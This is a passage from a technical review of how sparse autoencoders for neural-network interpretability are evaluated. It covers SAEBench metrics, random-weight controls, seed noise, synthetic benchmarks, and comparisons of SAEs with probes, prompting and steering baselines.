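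In SAEBench, the ranking of SAE designs changed from one metric to another. Among SAEs with 65,000 latents and an L0 in the usual range, Matryoshka SAEs were best or close to best on five of the eight metrics: absorption, sparse probing, RAVEL, SCR and TPP. Karvonen and colleagues put the Matryoshka SAEs' lead on SCR and absorption at 30 to 40 percent. Gated SAEs recovered more loss than P-annealing SAEs but had more absorption. ReLU SAEs were the worst on loss recovered, but those with an L0 above 200 had the highest scores of any design on sparse probing with one latent.

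As dictionary size rose from 4,000 to 65,000 latents, scores for loss recovered and automated interpretability generally improved for every design. Absorption got worse for all of them, though only slightly for Matryoshka SAEs. SCR scores fell for most designs but generally rose for Matryoshka SAEs, so their lead grew. Most other designs' SCR scores still fell with size when the team zeroed anywhere from 5 to 500 latents, which suggests the drop wasn't only because zeroing 20 latents removes a smaller share of a larger dictionary. The exception was ReLU SAEs, whose SCR scores also improved between 16,000 and 65,000 latents, though from a much lower starting point.

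These results are good evidence that better reconstruction doesn't reliably mean better performance on other tests. The evidence that Matryoshka SAEs are better in general is weaker, because it comes mainly from one layer of one model. Their lead on SCR did not appear in Pythia-160M. The team suggests that such a small model may represent concepts like professions too weakly for the test to work. That is plausible, but the result still hasn't been reproduced in a second model. Chanin's 2026 audit also found that SCR and TPP, two of the five metrics on which Matryoshka SAEs did well, are unreliable at their standard settings.

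*Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out that nested dictionaries don't guarantee that separate training runs will produce the same useful latents.

### Choices that remain open

Researchers who use SAEBench can still choose which results to emphasise. The standard collection covers two models, three dictionary sizes and six levels of sparsity, which makes 36 combinations. SCR and TPP each come in six versions, depending on how many latents the researcher sets to zero, and sparse probing comes in three. With the five other metrics, there are 20 scores for each combination and 720 comparisons between two designs. The comparisons overlap, but if a new design were only as good as an old one, it would still score higher in roughly half of them.

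The choice of sparsity can decide the result because different metrics give their best scores at different levels. Automated interpretability scores tend to be better at low L0, while TPP and RAVEL scores are often highest at an L0 above 400, well outside the usual range. SCR scores don't show this tendency towards high L0, although SCR is closely related to TPP. Karvonen and colleagues recommend an L0 of 50 to 150 as a compromise, and advise anyone proposing a new design to test it at several levels against baselines trained the same way.

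Scores also depend on the layer. SAEBench tested Gemma Scope, a separate public collection of SAEs with up to a million latents. Its unlearning scores were close to zero at the latest layer tested in both Gemma models, regardless of dictionary size, while its sparse probing scores rose in later layers. A researcher could make the same design look useful for either unlearning or sparse probing by choosing the layer.

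Another problem with SCR and TPP is how the number of zeroed latents was chosen. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024), who introduced both in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*, describe increasing the number until the SAEs differed significantly, though they acknowledge that the right number is an open question. Choosing a setting because it separates the SAEs makes a difference easier to find, whether or not that difference reflects quality. The final benchmark is more transparent because it publishes results for other settings alongside its main results, which use 20 latents. Rankings are similar from 5 to 50 latents but different at 500.

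SAEBench does not combine its eight metrics into one score, on the grounds that any weighting would be arbitrary and would hide trade-offs. This is reasonable, since someone who wants to remove a concept from a model has different needs from someone who wants readable labels. But it lets two papers each claim the best SAE on SAEBench by putting different metrics in their abstracts. A researcher could prevent this by naming the main metric, model, layer and sparsity before training.

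### Shared measures and remaining complaints

SAEBench did the most to address the complaint that researchers select which measures to report. Researchers can now evaluate a new design on tests they did not write, and readers can look up scores that a paper left out. Matryoshka SAEs are a partial exception, because Karvonen and Nanda worked on both the design and the benchmark. However, anyone can rerun the tests, and the design's success on absorption follows from how it works.

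Cherry-picking is also much less of a problem, because the automated interpretability score covers a random sample of latents and the other metrics are averages over fixed datasets. But the metrics that depend on labelled concepts cover only a small fraction of each dictionary, so an SAE could do well on professions and first letters even if most of its other latents were meaningless.

The benchmark tests some interpretations by intervention. RAVEL and unlearning are the strongest of these tests because they check what the model itself does after researchers change the autoencoder's latents. SCR and TPP check only the output of probes that the researchers trained, and the model may not use the information a probe relies on. None of these tests confirms the label of an individual latent.

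SAEBench does less to solve the problem of selected tasks. It tests every SAE on the same tasks, but the team could include only concepts with reliable labels, and those tend to be simple. In one check, a linear probe on the activations of an untrained Pythia-1B was right 84 percent of the time, compared with 94 percent for the trained model, so much of the information these tasks require is evidently available from the words alone. The unlearning test uses only one set of questions because Gemma-2-2B did too poorly on the others.

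SAEBench does little about uncorrected search, since it doesn't limit how many designs a researcher tries before reporting one, and its unlearning score is itself the best of up to 16 attempts. In a comment on the 2024 announcement of *SAEBench*, Karvonen estimated that training six SAEs of about 16,000 latents on Gemma-2-2B costs around a dollar, and suggested that AI agents could use such scores to search for better designs automatically. A search on that scale would also find designs that exploit flaws in the metrics. The team did run one useful control by training SAEs on an untrained model. These SAEs scored lower than those from the trained model on most metrics but higher on TPP, though the team warns that the metrics are meant for comparing SAEs on the same model.

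SAEBench mostly leaves open the complaint about comparisons with methods other than SAEs. It includes a few simple baselines, and SAE latents did better at sparse probing than single entries of the activation vector. On RAVEL, a supervised method scored 0.87, which Karvonen and colleagues treat as a ceiling. But the main results rank SAEs against one another, and they acknowledge that methods without SAEs do better on several of the benchmark's tasks.

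## Checks on the metrics themselves: random controls and reseeding

A shared benchmark helps only if its scores measure what researchers think they measure. Researchers can check this by running a test where there is nothing to find, running it where they already know the answer, or running it twice on the same SAE. Papers from late 2025 and 2026 did all of this, and several commonly used scores did badly.

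### Findings in a random network

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis, which did not correct for the number of places it tested, found places in the salmon's brain that seemed to respond to the emotions in the photographs. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, argue that interpretability methods produce similar false findings. They gave BERT random weights, ran 300 sentences from IMDb film reviews through it, and averaged the activations over each sentence. Several of the main directions of variation correlated with whether the sentence was positive or negative (p < 0.05). A simple probe also predicted sentiment better than chance on sentences it was not trained on.

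These two findings probably have different causes. When many meaningless directions are tested, a few will look significant by chance, which is the salmon error. The probe's success is harder to explain by chance, because it held up on new sentences. Random networks preserve structure in their input, as the SAEs on randomised transformers showed, so a probe can still pick up words like "terrible". Correcting for the number of tests would therefore remove the false correlations but not the probe's result. Comparing the results with those from other random networks addresses both problems.

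Méloux and colleagues turn this comparison into a formal test. The researcher runs the same analysis on B randomised copies of the network and computes

p = (1 + number of random copies that score at least as well as the trained network) / (B + 1)

The test compared probes on trained models with probes on 20 random copies. Probes on every layer of the trained BERT predicted sentiment far better than guessing, but no layer did significantly better than the random copies. For parts of speech, only the middle layers did significantly better. In a third experiment, probes predicted the locations of places from the activations of Pythia-160M, and the final layers clearly did better than randomised layers that received the same trained word embeddings.

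With 20 random copies, the smallest possible p is 1/21, or 0.048. If even one random copy does as well as the trained network, p rises to 0.095 and the result is no longer significant. Finding no difference for sentiment is therefore weak evidence that there isn't one. Correcting for tests on all 12 layers of BERT would require at least 239 random copies.

Méloux and colleagues call this test a very low bar. They think the deeper problem is non-identifiability, the statisticians' term for when several incompatible explanations fit the same evidence equally well, which often happens. The backup heads in the indirect-object task are one source of this problem, because a circuit can work well on its own with or without them.

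They propose that researchers treat an explanation as an estimate, as in the rest of statistics. The researcher specifies a set of questions about the network, a class of possible explanations, and a measure of error D. The best explanation e has the lowest value of

L(e) = average over questions q of D(true answer to q, answer that e predicts)

The problem is identifiable if only one explanation reaches the minimum, apart from differences the researcher has agreed to ignore. Researchers would also report a margin of error with each explanation. Méloux and colleagues present this framework as tentative, and their experiments cover only probes. The framework also lets researchers choose the questions, so they could still pick ones that suit a favourite explanation, although readers could see the choice.

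### Good reconstruction without the right features

Korznikov and colleagues tested SAEs on artificial data for which they knew every feature. They gave 3,200 features random directions in a 100-dimensional space and built each activation by adding about 20 of those directions. Their SAEs had 3,200 latents and a target L0 of 20, so the size and sparsity matched the data. For each true feature, they found the latent with the highest cosine similarity to it, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.

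When all the features were equally common, three of the four designs explained about 67 percent of the variance but found almost none of the features. BatchTopK's latents matched only 3 of the 3,200 features with a cosine similarity above 0.8. The fourth design, TopK, found 99.9 percent of them, so the problem was solvable. Korznikov and colleagues think TopK did better because it strictly enforces the number of active latents on each input, which leaves less room for alternative solutions.

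They then made features occur at different rates, from about once in 16 activations to once in 300,000, as features in real models probably do. Although all four designs now explained about 71 percent of the variance, TopK recovered 43 percent of the features, while BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka recovered only 7 to 9 percent. In a space of 100 dimensions, an SAE that can choose any 20 of 3,200 directions for each activation can come close to most activations without using the right directions.

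The SAEs tended to find the most common features. With the frequencies in this experiment, the most common 9 percent of features account for about 59 percent of all feature occurrences, and the most common 43 percent account for nearly 99 percent. An SAE that found exactly one of these sets would describe typical activations better than its low recovery rate suggests. But someone looking for a rare and dangerous behaviour needs the features that the SAEs missed.

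The artificial features also occurred independently of one another, unlike features in language. Korznikov and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison on SynthSAEBench, an artificial dataset that David Chanin and Adrià Garriga-Alonso published in 2026. Its features are correlated, and some occur only when a more general one does. The table gives results with 20 active latents. The last column shows the average cosine similarity between each true feature and its closest latent.

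| Design | Explained variance | Average similarity to true features |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.90 | 0.64 |
| JumpReLU | 0.84 | 0.44 |
| BatchTopK | 0.80 | 0.32 |
| Matryoshka | 0.77 | 0.31 |

Here the designs rank in the same order by explained variance as by feature recovery. Reconstruction may therefore be more useful for comparing designs than for judging whether any of them has found the true features. TopK's advantage may not carry over to real models. On Gemma-2-2B, SAEs with random parts came about as close to their fully trained versions with TopK as with other designs.

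In their original abstract, Korznikov and colleagues reported that SAEs recover only 9 percent of true features, without mentioning TopK, and concluded that current SAEs don't reliably decompose a model's internal mechanisms. In the revised abstract, which appears in the ICML 2026 listing, they limit the figure to three of the four designs and conclude only that the metrics can't certify that an SAE has learned meaningful features. The evidence supports this narrower claim better.

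### Autoencoders with random parts

For real language models, where nobody knows the true features, Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary SAEs with SAEs that could learn only in part. In an SAE, the encoder determines when each latent is active, and the decoder gives each latent a direction. They built three controls:

- **Frozen decoder:** each latent keeps a random direction, while the encoder trains normally.
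- **Soft-frozen decoder:** each latent starts with a random direction and must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to it. The encoder trains normally.
- **Frozen encoder:** the encoder's weights stay random. Training adjusts only the decoder and how strong a signal each latent needs to become active.

Korznikov and colleagues used the soft-frozen control because they suspected that SAEs get most of their reconstruction from small adjustments to random directions. They had observed that after 5 percent of the steps in ordinary training, most of a JumpReLU SAE's directions had barely moved, but it already explained 80 percent of the variance, compared with 86 percent at the end.

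The table shows results for BatchTopK SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, averaged over three seeds. Probing uses the single best latent for each concept, so guessing would score 0.5. Causal editing is the RAVEL test from SAEBench.

| SAE | Explained variance | Probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
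| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The paper's headline figures compare control scores of 0.69 on probing and 0.73 on editing with the trained SAE's 0.72 on both. The two control scores come from different controls, and no single control matches the trained SAE on both metrics. Choosing the best control for each metric favours the controls, much as reporting the best of several features favours a method. The gap on automated interpretability was similarly small (0.87 for the control against 0.90 for the trained SAE).

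The controls are still partly trained, a problem that is most serious for probing and interpretability because those tests depend only on when latents are active. Both decoder controls keep a fully trained encoder, which is the part these tests examine. The frozen encoder is the more relevant control, and it did worse. Its probing score of 0.64 is about 62 percent as far above guessing as the trained SAE's. Only about 30 percent of its latents scored above 0.7 on interpretability, while the trained SAE averaged 0.90. Even so, random activation patterns did surprisingly well. Korznikov and colleagues point out that a test that picks the best of 73,728 latents will find some that match the concept by chance.

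The soft-frozen decoder is also less random than its name suggests. Gemma's activations at this point have 2,304 dimensions, where two random directions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.02. A latent that moves as far as the rule allows, about 37 degrees, can reach a similarity of 0.6 with almost any direction. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of a given feature lying within reach of any latent is less than 1 in 10³¹⁵, but this is the chance of an exact match, and a partial match might be enough for editing. In a stricter version, where each latent had to keep a similarity of at least 0.95 to its starting direction, a latent could reach only about 0.31, and the editing score fell from 0.73 to 0.68. This small drop supports their view that the test doesn't require well-aligned directions.

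They also tested whether trained SAEs were significantly better than the controls, across two designs, two layers of Gemma-2-2B and one layer of Llama-3-8B. The trained SAEs were significantly better in all 30 comparisons on explained variance, 21 of 30 on probing, and 20 of 30 on editing. Each SAE had only three seeds, so some of the differences that weren't significant may also be real. The controls therefore came close to the trained SAEs but did not match them.

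Some close results probably reflect a weak test more than strong controls. An edit that changed nothing would score about 0.5 on RAVEL, because it would preserve the facts that weren't meant to change. On layer 19 of Gemma-2-2B, the trained BatchTopK SAE scored 0.51 and its controls scored between 0.49 and 0.51, so they may all have been editing very little.

Chanin, who co-wrote *SAEBench*, used two harsher controls in his 2026 audit of the benchmark. In one, he shuffled the decoder's directions so that each latent had the wrong one. In the other, he replaced the SAE's weights with random values and adjusted the cut-off to keep L0 about the same. The table shows averages over three runs, which used smaller test sets than usual.

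| Test | Trained SAE | Shuffled directions | Random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, five latents | 0.858 | 0.857 | 0.744 |
| Probing on 113 datasets | 0.881 | 0.881 | 0.745 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.790 | 0.790 | 0.694 |
| RAVEL | 0.697 | 0.290 | 0.291 |
| SCR, ten latents | 0.208 | −0.002 | −0.002 |
| TPP, ten latents | 0.046 | 0.004 | 0.002 |

The fully random SAE scored below the trained one on every test, so these scores respond to training. But without that comparison, 0.744 on probing might look like the score of a mediocre SAE that had learned something. Shuffling the directions had no effect on the first three tests, so a high score on them is not evidence that a latent's direction is right. Researchers rely on that direction when they use a latent to change what a model does. Chanin counts TPP among the tests that detect both faults, but the drop in its score,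 about 0.04, is only one and a half times the standard deviation between runs.

### How large a difference has to be

Chanin next ran each test five times on the same public SAE for Gemma-2-2B, changing only the random seed, which controls choices such as which latents a language model labels. Since the SAE stays the same, any change in its score is noise. If s is the standard deviation of the five scores, the smallest difference that one should trust between two SAEs, each tested once, is

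Δ = t × s × √2 ≈ 2.776 × 1.414 × s ≈ 3.93 s

The √2 accounts for the noise in both scores. The factor t, 2.776, sets a 95 percent confidence level and allows for the uncertainty in estimating s from five runs. If researchers knew the noise exactly, the combined multiplier would be 2.77 instead of 3.93.

| Test | Average score | Standard deviation | As a share of the average | Minimum reliable difference |
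|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probing on 113 datasets, one latent | 0.763 | 0.001 | 0.2% | 0.004 |
| RAVEL | 0.706 | 0.001 | 0.2% | 0.004 |
| Sparse probing, one latent | 0.722 | 0.009 | 1.2% | 0.035 |
| SCR, ten latents | 0.174 | 0.008 | 4.4% | 0.031 |
| TPP, 50 latents | 0.094 | 0.021 | 23% | 0.083 |

If two SAEs score 0.72 and 0.74 on sparse probing with one latent, we can't tell which is better, because the minimum reliable difference is 3.93 × 0.009, or 0.035. On TPP with 50 latents, an SAE would have to score about 0.18 to be reliably better than one that scored 0.094. With 20 latents, the setting for SAEBench's main results, the average score is 0.045 and the standard deviation is 0.016, so the minimum reliable difference is 0.063, which is larger than the average.

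Averaging several runs reduces the noise. With S runs per SAE, the multiplier becomes t√(2/S), where t also depends on S. Chanin's paper gives multipliers of roughly 1.6 for three runs and 1.0 for five, but his formula gives about 2.3 and 1.5. Anyone who used the printed values would accept some differences that are too small.

The noise varies by up to a factor of two between SAEs, so the values in the table are only a guide for other SAEs. The threshold also applies only to a single planned comparison. A researcher who made all 720 comparisons that SAEBench allows between two designs would expect about 36 to cross a 5 percent threshold even if the designs were equally good.

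### A perfect dictionary in the middle of the ranking

A repeatable score can still measure the wrong thing, so Chanin used SynthSAEBench to check whether SAEs with better scores had recovered more of the true features. The version he used has 16,384 features with known directions. Of these, 10,880 belong to 128 trees. Within a tree, a feature can be active only if its parent is, and features with the same parent are never active together.

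He trained 35 SAEs, using five designs at seven levels of sparsity, with 4,096 latents each. As his main measure of true quality, he paired each latent with a different true feature and averaged the pairs' cosine similarities. He then built artificial versions of three SAEBench tests and calculated the rank correlation between each test's scores and true quality. A correlation of 1 means the test ranks the SAEs correctly, 0 means its ranking is unrelated to quality, and −1 means its ranking is reversed. He left out automated interpretability, for the reason given earlier, and RAVEL, which needs a real language model to edit.

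| Test | Ten latents set to zero | 100 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCR | +0.65 | −0.15 | −0.64 |
| TPP | −0.03 | +0.46 | +0.60 |

Sparse probing did better, with correlations from +0.48 to +0.87 on features that the SAEs had room to learn, depending on the task and the number of latents. It was less useful for telling good SAEs apart, because with 16 latents nearly every SAE was more than 99 percent accurate on single features, although their true quality ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

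Chanin also built a perfect dictionary, whose 4,096 latents have the directions and exact activations of the 4,096 most common features. On SCR with ten latents, it scored below 11 of the 35 trained SAEs. This may be because the perfect dictionary represents an unwanted feature such as gender with only one latent. The test still sets ten latents to zero, so up to nine of them may carry information that the classifier needs. An SAE that spreads gender over ten latents wouldn't have this problem. The same mechanism could explain why SCR gets worse when it removes 500 latents, but Chanin's results don't establish the cause.

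TPP also gave odd results. With ten latents, its scores correlated better with true quality on features the SAEs had no room for (+0.42) than on features they could learn (−0.03). On a second measure of true quality, which tests whether each latent is active at the right times, TPP's correlations for learnable features were negative at every setting in the table.

Chanin repeated the analysis on three variants of the artificial data, and SCR's correlation among trained SAEs ranged from +0.90 to −0.10. He took this as a sign that the test is fragile. But each variant had only five trained SAEs, too few to estimate a correlation precisely. On the original data, SCR's correlation with ten latents was a respectable +0.65, and the stronger evidence against the test there comes from the perfect dictionary and from what happens during training.

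### Scores during training and between similar SAEs

Chanin trained four SAEs on Gemma-2-2B, two BatchTopK and two Matryoshka, and tested them repeatedly during training. Most scores improved, but SCR and TPP with 500 latents got worse for all four SAEs, and SCR with ten latents got worse for both BatchTopK SAEs. Anyone who took these declining scores at face value would stop training early.

A sound metric's score could still fall, because training aims at reconstruction and sparsity, and an SAE could improve on those while getting worse in some other way. For example, feature absorption increases as dictionaries grow, even though reconstruction improves. The decline in SCR and TPP scores is more convincing evidence against those metrics because they also did badly on data with known answers.

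Researchers usually compare a new design with a close relative, so Chanin also trained four variants of the Matryoshka design that differed only in how many nested dictionaries each training step used. He trained each variant with three seeds and tested every run at nine points. For each of 34 metrics, he split the variation in scores into three parts: differences between variants, differences between seeds, and changes from one test point to the next. In simulations with pure noise, differences between variants accounted for more than 20 percent of the total variation in fewer than one in 1,000 trials.

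Only seven of the 34 metrics passed that mark. Four measure basic properties of the SAE: the share of live latents, explained variance, and two other measures of reconstruction. The other three were RAVEL's combined score and probing on 113 datasets with one latent and with five. The evidence for RAVEL is weaker, because seeds accounted for about as much of its variation (26 percent) as variants did (25 percent), and its ranking of the four variants changed considerably from seed to seed.

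Each seed produced a different winner for nine of the 34 metrics. Random winners would produce this result for about 13 metrics, so Chanin treats it as an illustration and not as separate evidence. The average correlation between the metrics' rankings was +0.44 for the four very different SAEs, but only +0.08 for the Matryoshka variants. SAEBench can therefore support a claim that two very different designs differ, but rarely a claim that a small change to one design improved it.

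Chanin recommends dropping SCR and TPP. He considers sparse probing on 113 datasets the most reliable test after the basic reconstruction measures. SAEBench added this test after publication. The main differences from its original sparse probing test are the number of datasets, up from five, and how the classifiers are fitted. He also recommends reporting the original sparse probing test, automated interpretability and RAVEL's combined score. RAVEL's two components are much noisier than their average, because a run that scores higher on one tends to score lower on the other.

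The best-supported claim for Matryoshka SAEs is that they have low absorption, and Chanin's audit didn't test that metric. He tested behaviour during training on only one language model, and the Matryoshka variants may not have finished improving. Longer training or more seeds might reveal differences that didn't appear in this experiment.

### Latents that change with the seed

A stable average score can hide large changes in the latents. Chanin reports a 2025 finding by Paulo and Belrose that only about 30 percent of features were shared between training runs of the same SAE with different seeds. A latent a researcher names and studies in one run may therefore have no counterpart in the next, even if both runs get the same interpretability score.

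This result has at least two possible explanations. The model may have more features than the dictionary has room for, so each run finds a different selection. If every feature were equally easy to find, an overlap of 30 percent would suggest about 3.3 times as many features as latents. Alternatively, each run may divide the same information differently, in which case the unshared latents are partly products of the training run. For example, one SAE might have latents for "French" and "question", while another has latents for French questions and French statements. We can't tell from the overlap alone which explanation is right. Méloux and colleagues describe this kind of ambiguity.

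Song and colleagues proposed scoring SAEs on how consistent their latents are across training runs. Consistency would make it more reasonable to study a latent in detail, but it wouldn't show that the latent is meaningful. Principal component analysis, for example, gives the same directions every time it runs on the same data, but Cunningham and colleagues found those directions harder to label than SAE latents in the early layers of Pythia-70M.

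### Uncorrected search and selected measures

These results weaken the claim that shared benchmarks solved the problem of cherry-picked metrics. Everyone who uses SCR follows the same procedure, but researchers can choose the number of latents, and with 500 instead of ten, the score may rank better SAEs lower. Researchers also have fewer reliable metrics to choose from than the 34 listed. Of the seven that separated similar SAEs, four measure reconstruction or live latents, which is weak evidence of whether the latents are meaningful. Without those four and RAVEL, for which the evidence is mixed, only the larger probing test remains, and its score doesn't change when the latents have the wrong directions.

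Noise gives researchers another way to cherry-pick. Someone who ran TPP with 50 latents five times on one SAE and reported the best result would, on average, raise the score by about 26 percent without changing the SAE. Doing the same on the larger probing test would raise the score by less than 0.2 percent. A reader who sees only one number can't tell whether it is the best of several runs, so papers need to report the number of runs and the spread.

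Random controls correct for some of what a search can find by chance, but only if they randomise the right part. Randomising the language model tests whether a score depends on what the model learned, while randomising parts of the SAE tests whether it depends on what the SAE learned. An SAE with a frozen decoder is easy to beat on a test of directions but hard to beat on a test that uses only the encoder, so researchers and their critics can each choose the control that suits their argument.

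Korznikov and colleagues recommend training all three of their controls alongside every new design, with several seeds where possible, and comparing the design with the controls separately on each metric. Each of their SAEs took about 12 hours to train on one GPU, so training a new design and its three controls with three seeds each would take about 144 GPU-hours for one layer at one sparsity level.

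## Comparisons with simpler methods on practical tasks

An SAE can beat every random control and still be a worse tool than a much simpler method. Researchers can't tell this from reconstruction or label scores, because the simpler method may have nothing comparable to score, so they have to test both on the same task. Casper and his colleagues did this for image networks in 2023, and three teams did it for SAEs in early 2025.

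### Planted bugs in an image classifier

In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) planted 12 bugs, called trojans, in an image classifier so that they would know in advance what there was to find. Each trojan made the network give a particular wrong label when a trigger appeared. Four triggers were small patches, such as a smiley face that made the network label the image "bullfrog". Four were visual styles applied to the whole image, such as the texture of elephant skin. The other four were ordinary objects, such as a fork, which made the network label the image "cicada" about 31 percent of the time.

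The team first tested 16 saliency tools, which highlight the parts of an image that influenced the network's answer. Even on images that contained a trigger patch, most of the tools did little or no better than an edge detector, which marks outlines without using the network.

The main test covered nine feature synthesis methods, which construct images meant to make a model give a particular answer. A hundred people saw the images from each method and tried to pick each trigger from eight options, so random guessing would score 12.5 percent. No method averaged 50 percent. Even a 50 percent score would mean that only about 43 percent of people had recognised the trigger, if the rest guessed at random. No method reliably helped people find the style triggers, and the versions of feature visualisation closest to Olah and colleagues' 2017 method showed no convincing success.

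Real bugs may be harder to find than planted trojans, because planting a trojan tends to create an unusually strong link between trigger and answer, and people debugging a real model don't have eight options to choose from. But 12 trojans and one survey format are limited evidence for dismissing a tool. Casper had also helped develop three of the four best methods, so his complaint about researchers who design their own evaluations applies to his benchmark too.

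### Steering and detection in AxBench

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared SAEs with other methods for detecting a concept in text and for steering a model to write about it. The comparison covered two layers each of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, with 500 concepts per layer. The concepts came from Neuronpedia's labels for the SAEs being tested, so every concept had a latent that supposedly represented it. For the methods that need training, a language model wrote example texts containing each concept.

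The simplest of these methods, difference in means, calculates one direction per concept:

w = (average activation on text with the concept) − (average activation on text without it)

To detect the concept, the researcher measures how far an activation h points along w. To steer the model, they replace h with h + αw, where α sets the strength.

A language model rated each steered answer from 0 to 2 on whether it included the concept (c), followed the user's instruction (i) and read fluently (f). The overall score is the harmonic mean

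3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f)

which counts as 0 if any rating is 0. An answer with ratings of 2, 2 and 1 scores 1.5, but a fluent, relevant answer that never mentions the concept scores nothing. The researchers chose the strength on half of the test instructions and scored the method on the other half.

The table gives averages over the four layers. A detection score is the probability that a method ranks a text with the concept above one without it, so guessing scores 0.5.

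| Method | Detection | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoReFT (fine-tuning by small edits to activations) | – | 0.741 |
| LoRA (fine-tuning a small set of added weights) | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 (one direction trained for both jobs) | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE latent with the matching label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE latent chosen with the training examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
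| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | – |

Choosing latents by using the training examples instead of their published labels raised the detection score from 0.695 to 0.917, so the labels were responsible for much of the lower score. But a classifier that only counts words scored 0.914, and the better-chosen latents were no better for steering. Linear probes were among the best methods for detection and among the worst for steering, so a method's success at detecting a concept is little evidence that it can control that concept.

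Wu and colleagues developed ReFT-r1 themselves, so they had an interest in a benchmark where it does well. That interest doesn't explain why prompting and difference in means also beat SAEs. Prompting has an advantage because developers train these models to follow instructions, but someone who just wants text about baseball has no reason to give up that advantage.

### Probes with scarce, skewed or noisy data

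SAEBench's sparse probing metric compares SAEs mainly with one another. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested whether an SAE helps someone who already has ordinary classifiers. They collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as predicting whether a headline made the front page, and worked mainly with Gemma-2-9B. Their SAE probes used the 16 or 128 latents whose average activity differed most between the two classes. They compared these probes with logistic regression on the raw activations and four other standard methods.

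They imitated a practitioner who tries several methods and keeps the one that does best on validation data. Suppose logistic regression scores 0.90 on validation data and 0.88 on test data, while an SAE probe scores 0.91 and 0.87. A practitioner with both would choose the SAE probe and score 0.01 lower on the test. Choosing by validation score stops researchers from picking the SAE's best results after seeing the test scores.

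With plenty of balanced data, the practitioner chose an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance fell slightly. Kantamneni and colleagues expected this. They thought SAEs would help more in difficult conditions, where using a few meaningful latents might keep a classifier from fitting noise. They cut the training data to as few as two examples and made one class as rare as 5 percent, but SAE probes still gave no meaningful average improvement. When they flipped up to half of the training labels and compared the two methods directly, a single SAE probe did no better than logistic regression.

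SAE probes also often did worse than logistic regression when the test data differed from the training data. One latent was labeled "mentions of living rooms", with no language specified. It detected the phrase "living room" in English almost perfectly, with a score of 0.99. When the researchers translated the test sentences into French, its score fell to 0.64 because it wasn't active on the French phrase at all.

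An earlier Anthropic study had found a slight advantage for SAE probes, and Kantamneni and colleagues show how a weak baseline could produce one. Their own SAE probes beat the alternatives on 2.2 percent of datasets when they used only the last token of each text, and on 19.6 percent when they used each latent's highest value anywhere in the text. The researchers then gave the baseline the whole text too, training a probe that learns which tokens to weight most heavily, and the SAE figure fell to 8.7 percent. Much of the apparent advantage had come from using more of the text. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a post about the study, they write that they "really wanted SAEs to win" but repeatedly saw apparent advantages shrink against stronger baselines.

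### Google DeepMind's test on harmful requests

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a similar result. Their team had released Gemma Scope, the SAEs that *AxBench* and Kantamneni and colleagues tested on Gemma. They reasoned that if SAEs were ever going to help with ambitious goals, such as detecting a deceptive model, they should already be useful for something simpler.

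The task was to detect harmful intent in requests to Gemma-2-9B. The final test used new datasets and new jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get around a model's safety training. It also included harmless requests that look harmful, such as a request to repeat a dangerous question in capital letters. The team expected a probe that used only a few latents not to rely on superficial patterns, and so to perform better on the new data.

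An ordinary linear probe scored 0.999 on the new data. Probes that used a single latent couldn't fit the training data. With about 20 latents, SAE probes did well on familiar kinds of data but distinctly worse on new kinds, the opposite of what the team had predicted. Further training of the SAEs on chat data closed only about half the gap. SAE reconstructions also lose relevant information. A linear probe trained on them scored 0.048 lower on the new data than one trained on the original activations, and the extra training reduced this difference to 0.039.

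The linear probe was nearly perfect, so SAEs could at best have matched it. Nanda, who leads the team, wrote that he would have been satisfied with a close second, but that a large gap suggested the SAEs had failed to find the right concepts.

Smith and colleagues announced that they would give basic SAE research lower priority, and speculated that the field had invested too much in it. They called the probing results disheartening but not enough on their own to justify the change. Their decision also rested on other teams' negative results on probing, unlearning and steering, and on known faults such as feature absorption. They still expected SAEs to be useful for investigating puzzling behaviour.

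Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher, disputed what the experiment showed about SAEs. He thought even a perfect SAE might not produce probes that generalise much better than ordinary ones. In his view, the experiment tested whether classifiers work better when they depend on few concepts, and a failure counts more against interpretability as a whole than against SAEs. Smith and colleagues had themselves suggested that harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, in which case even a perfect SAE could fail the test. That possibility weakens the case that the SAEs were badly made, but it doesn't help anyone choose a detector.

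### Badly chosen or badly trained latents

Some researchers think these tests used the wrong latents. *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering* (2026) notes that latents that are good for reconstruction are not necessarily useful for steering. Wu and colleagues also conceded that Neuronpedia's labels tend to describe particular words and miss more abstract concepts.

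The best evidence for this reply comes from Jørgensen and Hansen's *Steering LLMs?* (2026). They labelled latents with the tags that users give to posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. For example, a latent matched the tag "baseball" if it was active on most posts with that tag and few without it. They also required signs that the latent affects the model's output, and kept the 50 best matches.

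Latents chosen this way came close to *AxBench*'s scores for LoRA but not for prompting. On Gemma-2-9B, the model Jørgensen and Hansen used, LoRA averaged 0.59 in *AxBench*, SAEs 0.17 and prompting 1.07. Poor labels and poor selection therefore seem to explain much of SAEs' low score in *AxBench*. Jørgensen and Hansen tuned their method on one layer and seven Stack Exchange sites and held out another layer and four sites to check it, which reduces the risk of overfitting.

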